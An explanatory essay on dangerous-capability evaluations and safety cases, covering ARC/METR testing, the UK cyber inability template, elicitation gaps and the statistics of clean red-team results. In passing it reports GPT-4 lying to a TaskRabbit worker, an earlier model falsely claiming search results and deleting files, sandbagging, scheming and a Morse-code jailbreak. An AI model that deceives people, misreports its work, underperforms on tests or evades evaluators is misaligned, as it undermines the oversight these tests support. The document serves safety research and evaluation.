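# Dangerous-capability evaluations as a standard of inability, not of safety

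## What a dangerous-capability evaluation certifies

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform tasks that would enable catastrophic harm, such as designing a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network or copying itself onto new servers. Developers run these tests on their most advanced models, usually before release, and outside organisations and government institutes run their own. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing command-line AI agents, describes the tests as central to understanding catastrophic risk from AI. When a model fails them, developers and regulators tend to conclude that it is too weak to be dangerous. That conclusion may well be right, but it leaves open what the model would do if it were stronger.

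OpenAI had two separate worries about GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The model might help somebody make a weapon, and it might act against the people using it. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's accompanying document on risks and testing, describes how red teamers (experts who try to draw harmful output from a model) asked both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. GPT-4 saved them time, in some cases several hours. But its answers were often too vague or impractical to use, the longer ones contained more errors, and the red teamers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough, on its own, for anyone to build such a weapon, which roughly answers the first worry.

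The system card contains less about the second worry than its headings suggest. Under "power-seeking" it describes tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that connected GPT-4 to a simple program through which the model could run code. ARC tested whether the model could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at all three. These tests measured an ability, although the word "power-seeking" suggests an inclination. In the best-known task, the model had to persuade a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The lie shows that GPT-4 could deceive a stranger while doing a job that someone had given it. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 would deceive its own user unasked, and ARC's tests would not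 have settled that even if the model had failed every task.

*When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it were trying to, from alignment evaluations, which test under what circumstances it would actually try. Capability is what a model is able to do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it is free to act. Alignment requires more than a good record of propensity, because an aligned model pursues the goals its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Harmless behaviour in the laboratory is therefore evidence of alignment but not proof of it.

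*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts among the dangerous capabilities those that would help a misaligned system evade human oversight, such as the ability to copy its own weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) to a new server. A test for such a capability measures skill, even though the scenario behind it involves bad intentions. A weak model would fail the test whether its goals were hostile or benign.

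### Something to enforce

A regulator who wants to keep dangerous models off the market needs a requirement that a developer can visibly meet or miss. "The model must be aligned" was useless as a requirement because nobody knew how to certify alignment. Dangerous-capability tests were more practical, since anyone with access to a model could give it a task and see whether it finished.

Beth Barnes, who led ARC's evaluation team, argued in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (2023) that any reasonable person would gladly sign a commitment that really tracked existential risk, but that "lack of good measurement and difficulty trusting auditors" stood in the way. *Regulatory Markets*, an article on AI governance, argues that statutes, regulations and court decisions are poor instruments for controlling AI systems, and that almost all government efforts to regulate AI have therefore relied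 on technical standard-setting bodies. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) cite a proposed California bill that would have developers provide a "positive safety determination" that excludes hazardous capabilities. They call such requirements nebulous because it was unclear which assumptions underlay the evaluations and how other kinds of evidence should count.

It is much easier to settle whether a model set up a working server than whether its goals are sound, but not just anyone can check a capability. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* cautions that there is no self-evident or value-free way to make a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" workable. Barnes conceded that her team's own tests were expensive and partly subjective. The team could not let a model defraud real people, so someone had to make up the victim's replies, and for some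 tasks a person had to judge whether the model had succeeded.

### The first tests, and the split between ability and inclination

Barnes's team, then known as ARC Evals and now as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), focused its early work on whether people could get a model to replicate on its own, gather resources and avoid shutdown, with fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) if necessary. The team chose this threshold because many of the catastrophes it could imagine involved a stage in which a model makes copies of itself and becomes hard to stop. Barnes described a trial with text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most capable public models. The model had to improve the program it was running in by adding a reminder of how much text it could still take in. It searched the code in a sensible way and got a blank result, but then reported that it had found matches and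 summarized them. It also tended to delete all the files on its server, which ended the attempt.

The GPT-4 tests followed the same plan under tighter limits. ARC had several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them, and it never had the version OpenAI released, which was better in some of the ways that had limited the earlier ones. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR later asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. The work took place under a non-disclosure agreement, with no formal expectation that it would influence deployment. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a magazine interview, Barnes said she wanted someone to check whether potentially very dangerous systems were safe before people built them, and certainly before they released them, but the team only knew how to measure what the models were able to do.

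Its first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), named the tested ability autonomous replication and adaptation. *ARC Evals new report*, the post announcing it, concluded that without access to fine-tuning, it seemed highly unlikely that casual users of the tested versions of GPT-4 or Claude could come close to the threshold. The finding does not cover other versions, more skilled users or fine-tuned models, and the same post notes that better prompting and better surrounding software could make the agents more capable.

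In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes, turned this practice into a general scheme. The paper proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and for alignment, meaning their propensity to use capabilities for harm. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. It defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its working rule was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment.

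The rule explains why an evaluator can test capability without knowing anything about alignment. The evaluator assumes that the model or its user has the worst intentions and asks whether the model is capable enough to carry them out. If not, the developer doesn't need to find out what the intentions are. If so, Shevlane and colleagues wanted very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that the model would behave as intended.

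They expected this assurance to be the hardest part. A language model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down would be poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to preserve itself. Hubinger gave a further reason. If a model hides an ability and evaluators fine-tune it on the relevant task, the training rewards success and so should reveal the ability, unless the model can manipulate its own training, which Hubinger thought would long remain difficult. Fine-tuning puts no such pressure on a model that feigns good behaviour, because the model already produces the answers its evaluators hope to see.

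Hubinger argued that capability tests would be enough for the time being, because the models of 2023 mostly lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, but that they would later become insufficient. He suggested that evaluations should then test how well developers understand their own models. A developer would have to show that it knew what sort of model its training had produced, for instance by studying the model's internal workings throughout training. He admitted that nobody knew how to measure such understanding. He also advised against writing purely behavioural tests, which involve no fine-tuning, into regulation, because a model that detected that it was being tested could adjust its answers. Governments and companies nonetheless had some capability tests they could use, but very little for evaluating developers' understanding.

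### Safety cases and the four kinds of argument

A test score does not by itself establish that a model is safe enough to release. Somebody has to explain why the score matters, usually in what is called a safety case, a term from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer states an objective and the conditions under which the argument holds, and reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year. An evaluation result would be one piece of evidence for such a claim, connected to it by several steps of argument.

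Getting from the result to the claim usually involves a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) gives a common example from companies' published policies. If a model can guide a novice through developing a biological weapon, its developer needs strong assurance that the model will refuse to do so and that nobody can steal the weights and train the refusals away. Ruling out a threshold means concluding from evidence that the model is below it. Buhl and colleagues add that the developer must justify the threshold itself, by showing that systems below it are safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

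Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer can make for a system's safety into four kinds. The argument from inability is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The argument from control is that the system could not cause one given the measures around it, such as monitoring. The argument from trustworthiness is that the system could do great harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. The argument from deference is that AI advisers at least as credible as human experts have judged the system safe.

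Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as systems grew more powerful. Inability came first mainly because the early models really were incapable. Barnes said that when her team tried to get text-davinci-003 to do dangerous things, they did not run into refusals, and the only reason to feel safe was that the model was "not actually able to" do them. A year later, in the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), she said that METR cared about whichever evaluation the safety argument most depended on, which for the models of the day was the capability evaluation.

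A developer who argues from inability also has less to prove. A control argument depends on the monitoring working in deployment. An argument from trustworthiness has to account for rare inputs that no evaluator tried and for models that behave well while they wait for an opportunity. Clymer and colleagues thought that doing this for advanced systems would probably require fundamental advances in research. Inability arguments have a weakness too, because they assume that the testers are about as inventive as the people who would misuse the model, but developers in 2023 and 2024 could at least attempt them with existing methods. Buhl and colleagues found the inability argument implicit in the companies' own safety frameworks.

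### The case for the standard

Inability has several advantages as a standard for governing weak models. Outsiders can test it by repeating a task and can dispute the result. It also still protects when other safeguards fail. If thieves take the weights of a model that cannot help with a weapon, or users talk it out of its refusals, they gain little that is dangerous, whereas one round of fine-tuning may remove the good conduct of a capable model that depends on refusal training. Because the evaluator assumes the worst about intentions, a sound inability argument covers both malicious users and misaligned models.

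The standard also requires little of developers while their models are weak. Under an if-then commitment, a company promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a specific capability, so a developer whose models stay below the threshold only has to keep testing. This makes the standard acceptable to people who disagree about the future. Painter, METR's policy director, points out that someone who considers dangerous capabilities remote, or thinks the whole idea is nonsense, should have no complaint, because if he is right the policy will never require an intervention. Someone who expects those capabilities soon gets a response that the company has worked out in advance. Two years earlier, Barnes had reasoned similarly that a company might well agree to act on a sign of danger that it did not expect to see.

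Painter also reports a benefit inside the companies. Managers who might otherwise treat security and safety work as good publicity can see that it may one day delay their next model, so they hire for it. By February 2025, up to 20 companies had signed the Seoul AI summit commitments, which obliged them to publish policies of this type.

A developer can rely on this easier standard only while its model lacks the dangerous capability. Painter mentions that developers with fewer than 30 employees might then have to halt research and put the entire team to work on the required security. By then he also thought that inability was becoming harder to argue for almost every kind of threat. METR had spent months devising AI research tasks that would take a human expert eight hours, and models were already doing about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. He advised companies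 to prepare safety cases based on internal controls, monitoring and alignment, and warned that this would be difficult. METR's own work has moved some way in that direction. In October 2025 and March 2026, it published external reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. That risk depends on what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do.

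## The UK template for arguing that a model cannot cause serious cyber harm

Developers who argued from inability in 2023 and 2024 often published their test results without explaining why those results meant that a model was safe. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out that reasoning for cyberattacks. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The AI system in their paper is hypothetical, so the template shows where a developer would put test results but doesn't contain any.

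*Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AI Security Institute's post introducing the paper, says that anyone who cites capability tests as proof of safety already relies on an unstated argument of this kind. Once the steps are written down, a critic can say which one he rejects, and a developer can see which one is likely to fail for a stronger model. The institute reported that feedback on the paper had already revealed many such disagreements. Goemans and colleagues offered the template as a proof of concept and said that it did not guarantee safety, because some of its claims could turn out to be false. They chose cyberattacks because researchers already understood that risk fairly well, and inability because it is the simplest argument for why a system will not do something.

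### From the top claim to a test score

The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. An argument links a claim to more specific claims below it, either by splitting it into parts or by replacing it with a similar claim that is easier to check. Evidence supports the claims at the bottom. If a step depends on an assumption, the template states the assumption beside it as a further claim. It also records objections showing how a step could fail, which it calls "defeaters".

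The template's top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to an outside judgement that also weighs the benefits. They avoid a numerical limit like the one in Buhl and colleagues' example, because nobody could yet reliably convert evaluation results into a probability of harm. They then divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which would use methods not yet known. For conventional attacks, the developer must show that the system would give attackers no uplift in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.

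A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. The paper ranks attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced state, and defines uplift as help that raises an attacker to a higher tier. In one risk model, a "technical non-expert" wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as a water supplier's systems. This attacker might be a data analyst who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier up is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has the same budget but one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to show that the model cannot make the non-expert as effective as the apprentice.

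Evaluators cannot responsibly test this on a real water supplier, so they need proxy tasks, which are safe exercises whose results indicate how the model would do at the real task. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One suite covers finding vulnerabilities. The model might have to identify which file in a program contains a flaw and then which code causes it, and the hardest tasks involve complex new flaws that existing tools would miss. A second suite covers exploiting vulnerabilities, including attacks on websites and operating systems. Ideally, evaluators would also give the tasks to real apprentices, who could search the internet but not use the model, and use their score as the threshold.

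The developer next decides how to run the tasks. Software can run and grade the model automatically, a person can give the model hints as it works, or volunteers can attempt the tasks with the model's help in a controlled experiment. One setting may not be enough, since an attacker who builds an agent around the model may get more out of it than one who only chats with it. The paper works through the setting with hints in full. The lowest-level claim in that part of the argument is that the system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline". The evidence for it is the score and a second review to catch mistakes.

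The argument then works back up from the test result, in which the model scored no better than an apprentice. If the evaluators brought out its full ability, it cannot do better in that setting. If the settings also cover the ways the analyst might use it, it cannot do better for him either. If the tasks are good proxies, it cannot raise him to the apprentice's level against real infrastructure. If his is among the easiest routes to serious harm, the harder routes are probably closed too. A critic can challenge each of these assumptions separately.

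Some weaknesses are easy to see when the argument is laid out this way. A model that exactly matched the apprentice would satisfy the bottom claim, yet the risk model counts help up to the apprentice's level as uplift. Rewording the claim would fix this. The inference from easy attacks to hard ones is a more serious problem, because it holds only if models and people find roughly the same things difficult. A model with uneven skills might fail a beginner's exercises and still be useful to an expert.

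### Attacks that nobody has thought of

Evaluators cannot write a proxy task for an attack that nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues therefore rely on the developer to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline quickly if necessary. This makes the safety case closer to an argument from control than strictly one from inability, because one of the two claims under the top claim depends on what the company does after release. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before monitoring detects it and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its own product.

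Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks without explaining why the evidence supports it. They also criticize safety cases of this kind more broadly for treating a system as safe because its developer found no problems at release. An aircraft, they argue, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of that process.

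The narrower objection seems right, and an earlier attempt to supply the missing argument shows how hard that is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) supposes, for illustration, that a developer could detect a novel attack and withdraw the system within seven days, and that no past novel attack had cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection. But the paper also points out that attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time before anyone notices, so seven days may be optimistic.

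They also calculated how sure a developer would have to be of each part of such an argument. For a fragment with seven independent parts, all of which must hold, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. If the developer is only 95% sure of each part, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70%, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts. Barrett and colleagues note that separate lines of support for the same claim could raise confidence.

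Their attempt to put probabilities on the template's eight defeaters deserves less weight. They had instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a panel of 50 experts, whose opinions were hardly independent because they all came from the same model. The panel gave seven of the eight defeaters probabilities between 62% and 73%.

### What would make each premise false

Eight months before the template appeared, Clymer and colleagues set out the standard inability argument as six premises, which the cyber example fits closely. One premise is that a red team has identified the strategies by which people or the model itself could cause the harm. This premise is false if the team missed a method that would work for attackers. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, point out that there is no agreed procedure for making such a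 list complete. In cybersecurity, governments may keep some attack methods secret, so Goemans and colleagues recommend working with national authorities. They also admit that tiers of skill do not capture the volume of attacks. A model might make the data analyst no more skilled but still let him attack a thousand targets instead of ten.

The argument also requires that any model able to cause the harm could do the proxy tasks. A model that failed the tasks but could still cause the harm would refute this. Goemans and colleagues describe a proxy task as one on which performance is *correlated* with the real ability, which makes failure some evidence of inability but not enough to rule out the harm. Elsewhere they state the stronger condition that failure at the tasks should imply that the risk model is of no concern. Commercial pressure could push evaluators towards tasks that the model happens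 to do badly, and Goemans and colleagues suggest outside validation as a partial remedy.

A capability that seems necessary for harm can easily turn out not to be. Google DeepMind argued in its inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, partly because that would take stealth on the level of the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) responds with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers although nobody was hiding anything. The outage was an accident rather than sabotage, but it shows that a single change made through ordinary channels can be enough to cause severe harm.

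The model must then fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning. A single score above the threshold would refute this premise, but poor measurement could hide such a result, since volunteers have less at stake than criminals. Goemans and colleagues raise this problem of motivation for both the baseline and uplift experiments. If the apprentices who set the baseline do not try hard, the threshold comes out too low, which errs on the side of caution, whereas unmotivated volunteers working with the model make it look less helpful than it is.

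Fine-tuning must bring out the model's ability, and Clymer and colleagues list several ways it may fail to. The training data may be too scarce or too uniform, the optimisation may fail, or the demonstrations may leave out a method the model could use. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by writing a simulation. Training it only on exact derivations makes it less likely to write one. Fine-tuning may also fail on capture-the-flag tasks because they take many steps, and after a few steps of its own a model may be in a situation unlike any in its training examples. A state might also have a private collection of vulnerabilities that makes better training data than anything the evaluators own.

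The red team must be about as inventive as the attackers, so the developer has to work out who the attackers are, what resources they have and how badly they want to succeed. Goemans and colleagues accept a modest effort at elicitation where the attacker in the risk model is unsophisticated. That effort could be inadequate if a skilled person builds a good attack tool around the model and passes it on, because the data analyst would then be attacking with an expert's software. Goemans and colleagues already define the analyst as having commercial AI models and basic AI tools.

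### Improvements after release

Finally, the model must remain incapable for as long as it is in use. A test covers a model with particular tools and prompts, and all three can change afterwards. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps learning in deployment and, after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, infers steps towards a weapon that it did not know before. Anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further. Techniques for using models also improve. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering, is one of several that have made language models substantially more capable in practice.

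Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch public leaderboards and technical forums for new techniques, and set thresholds low enough that a moderate improvement does not make the model dangerous. They concede that developers will miss some techniques, because some people have reasons to keep their methods secret. A developer that spots an improvement can retest the model and withdraw it if the weights are still private, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

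For an open model, the argument then depends almost entirely on the margin of safety, the distance between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous tasks. A model that cannot do even those, such as OpenAI's early GPT-2, is unlikely to become catastrophic through better prompting or software. The margin shrinks for stronger models, and the AI Security Institute says that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold. Doubts about the proxies, the threshold or a model's honesty in testing matter little when the score is far below the threshold, but any of them could change the conclusion when it is close.

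A firm that builds its product on someone else's model has even less control. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that the provider may update the model without telling the firm, leaving the firm with a safety case for a system it no longer runs. Even the original developer has conflicting aims. The external review of DeepMind's case calls it a fundamental concern that the developer will be working to add many of the abilities that the case relies on the model not having. This conflict is hard to avoid in cybersecurity because repairing a vulnerability requires finding it first.

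### Why alignment is not among the premises

None of the six premises concerns what the model is inclined to do. Balesni and colleagues make the reason visible in a formula for the risk from scheming, by which they mean the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend:

P(harm from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(harm results, if it does)

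Alignment affects the middle factor. A valid argument that the model is incapable of serious harm shows that the last factor is close to zero, so the product is too, even if the model is certain to scheme. This is the main strength of such an argument, and the external reviewers, who were otherwise critical, credited DeepMind's case with avoiding "the harder problem of proving alignment directly".

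A misaligned model that lacks the ability to cause serious cyber harm still can't cause it, but one that has the ability could score low by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. The inability argument would then look sound even though it was false. Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Their answer is again fine-tuning, which they expected a scheming model to resist only after a sudden jump in capability. They suggest tracking how a family of models improves in order to notice such a jump. They add that sandbagging matters less where the only concern is misuse, which is true as long as the model also hides its skill from criminals.

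Suppose that the developer's next model easily beats the apprentice baseline and that further tests confirm the danger. The last factor is no longer small, so without some outside restraint the developer needs a reason to think that the middle one is. It has never had any evidence that the model will behave well, because the task scores, baselines and elicitation records are all about ability. Clymer and colleagues rated the scalability of inability arguments as weak, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

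The developer can reuse parts of the template, since the AI Security Institute expects that arguments from safeguards will still include some claims about inability. But the developer would have to build and test the safeguards first. Goemans and colleagues leave alignment to a possible future safety case with a broader scope. Balesni and colleagues, writing in the same month, thought the science of alignment arguments was too immature for any safety case to rely mainly on alignment.

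## How much a failed test proves

The lowest claim in the UK template is a test score, and the rest of the argument assumes that it reflects the best the model can do. An episode from 2024 shows how badly that assumption can fail. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of security tests for language models that a team at Meta released in April of that year. Some of the tests concerned buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there and overwrites what lies next to it. The model received a short C program with such an error and had to find an input that would change a particular number in memory. It scored 1.0 for setting the number to the required value and 0.5 for overwriting the memory with anything else.

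Most models scored zero, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded from all their exploitation tests that language models in their present state were not likely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same tasks. They thought the original set-up was unrealistically difficult because the model had to reply with only the finished input, without writing out its reasoning or trying anything out. Their system, Naptime, let the model browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and have its solution checked automatically, in up to 16 steps. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's average score on the buffer-overflow tasks.

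| Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, rerun by Project Zero | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rise from 5% to 71% on a single attempt and 100% on several is a rise in average scores that include partial credit, though people often cite the figures as shares of the vulnerabilities exploited. When Glazunov and Brand reran the original prompt, the models earned only partial credit, so GPT-4 Turbo did not fully exploit any program in up to 20 attempts. The 100% average means that it exploited all of them, so the usual figures understate the change.

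Better tools did not help every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, reached 0.19 in 20 attempts with the original prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored almost as low at first, at 0.26, but reached up to 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. An evaluator who had stopped at 0.26 would have attributed the failure to the model rather than to its instructions.

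A faulty test can also overstate a model's ability. In a related group of tasks on memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime, but many of the programs contained an unintended shortcut, and the score fell to 0.55 once Glazunov and Brand removed it. They also thought the models would need to improve substantially before they mattered to a security researcher's daily work, which is largely finding the right place to look. These exercises, by contrast, always contain a bug, and the model has the information it needs to reach it. Bhatt and colleagues' practical conclusion about the models of 2024 may therefore well have been correct, even though their scores were not good evidence for it.

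### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they use the Naptime result to argue that a failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability. The evaluators may have failed to bring the ability out, and they have no principled way to tell when they have got the most out of a model. A test can still establish a lower bound on ability, because a model that completes a task has shown that it can.

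This effort is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists careful prompting and access to external tools among the ways to improve a model's performance after training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a particular test brings out and what a better attempt would bring out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a test configuration unless it comes with a description of how the evaluators elicited the capability.

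Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may narrowly fail at every part of a dangerous task and so look safe on every test, even though a few worked examples from a user might enable it to do every part.

Evaluators can miss weaknesses in a model's refusals as well as hidden skills. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when the request came in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. The cause was similar to that of a missed skill, since nobody had thought to ask in that way.

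Barnett and Thiergart argue that even more thorough testing cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. This is true if an upper bound has to be certain. They also make the stronger claim that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That depends on how likely a capable model would have been to succeed in the same test, which varies greatly between tests.

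### The safety buffer

Developers also use failed tests to decide whether they may continue training. They want a warning before they build a dangerous model, so they test for a precursor, an easier ability they expect to appear before the dangerous one. The distance between the two is called the safety buffer. Barnett and Thiergart say that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies explicitly discussed this buffer and that OpenAI's implicitly depended on it.

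A developer might test its model for a precursor to a dangerous ability each time it doubles the computing power used for training. It assumes the next doubling is safe if the precursor is absent, and stops to put safeguards in place if the precursor is present. This works as long as a test always detects the precursor at least one doubling before the dangerous ability appears.

The buffer may be narrower than the developer thinks, so that a model shows no precursor at one test but has both the precursor and the dangerous ability by the next. Testing more often or choosing an easier precursor would help. There may also be no buffer, because a common cause produces both abilities together. In that case the developer gets no warning however often it tests.

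Training compute is a poor measure of the interval because a model can become more capable while its compute stays the same. GPT-4 Turbo went from solving none of the buffer-overflow tasks to solving all of them without further training. Barnett and Thiergart warn that better elicitation could raise precursor and dangerous abilities at the same time. Naptime is a rough example of how that might look, though its tasks were not themselves dangerous.

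They argue that nothing guarantees the expected order, which is weaker than evidence that the order usually fails. For misuse, the developer can also test the finished model again before releasing it. That test would come too late for a misaligned model, which might already do harm during training or while the developer uses it internally.

### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint, tries to calculate how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. An evaluator sends a model a number of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and gets none. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the risk is elevated and that it is acceptable, and asks how probable the clean result is under each. The ratio of the two probabilities is

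Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Here n is the number of prompts, p_u is the rate of harmful answers if the risk is elevated, and p_s is the rate if it is acceptable. The evaluator updates the odds of elevated risk by multiplying them by Λ₀. A value of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a value near 0 almost rules out elevated risk.

If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds that the risk is elevated by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. After 138 clean prompts, the odds have been multiplied by 0.995^138, or almost exactly one half. An evaluator who began at even odds, a 50% chance that the risk was elevated, would now put the chance at 33%.

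If the harm is ten times rarer, with an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, even 520 clean prompts, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench, give a ratio of only 0.77. The same evaluator moves from 50% to about 44%. Across 520 prompts, one would expect about half a harmful answer at the elevated rate and about a quarter of one at the acceptable rate, so seeing none is unsurprising either way.

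For rare harms the formula is close to e^(−n(p_u − p_s)), so what counts is the difference in the number of harmful answers that the two hypotheses lead one to expect. Halving the odds takes a difference of about 0.69. The number of prompts needed therefore grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer, as Kaur's figures show:

| Harm rate if the risk is elevated | Clean prompts to halve the odds | To cut them to a tenth | To cut them to a hundredth |
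|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds should fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, they need the figures in the last column.

Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most that anyone could feasibly run. If a clean result must at least halve the odds, then no feasible benchmark can provide that evidence for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, which is 0.69 divided by half of 100,000. This boundary assumes that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, the trials are approximately independent, and the rule for what counts as harmful stays fixed. A stricter rule that also counted borderline answers would raise the measured rate, which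 might lift a harm above the boundary. Requiring a clean result to cut the odds to a hundredth would raise the boundary itself to about 9 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of weapons assistance falls below the boundary, because nobody has measured the rates well enough.

Real test sets violate the assumption of independence more obviously than any other. They contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse others from the same template. If each template has 25 prompts and the correlation among them is only 0.1, Kaur's rough correction divides the number of prompts by 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones.

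A few hundred clean answers are still substantial evidence against a harm that would occur about once in a hundred prompts, and Kaur objects to critics who treat such tests as nearly worthless. Even for rarer harms, a clean result sets an upper limit on the rate. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the rate for prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. That limit is still far too high to show that a product answering millions of questions is safe.

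In Kaur's comparison, at a 1% harm rate and 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, so the comparison doesn't weigh evidence of safety against evidence of risk. At those rates, one would expect five harmful answers if the risk were elevated and two or three if it were acceptable, and a single one is fewer than either. Kaur notes that for a test of this size the direction changes at a harm rate of about 0.27%, below which a single harmful answer favours the elevated-risk hypothesis.

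### Getting more from each prompt

Kaur's calculation counts each answer as harmful or not. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, gets more information from the same prompts by estimating how probable a harmful answer is to each one. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in a thousand is riskier than one it would refuse a million times in a row, but an evaluator who tries each prompt once will probably see only refusals.

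"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" ranks test prompts by their probability of producing a harmful response, takes the ten riskiest, and fits a line relating a transformed version of that probability to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line forecasts the probability for the worst prompt among many more. In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts, based on 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

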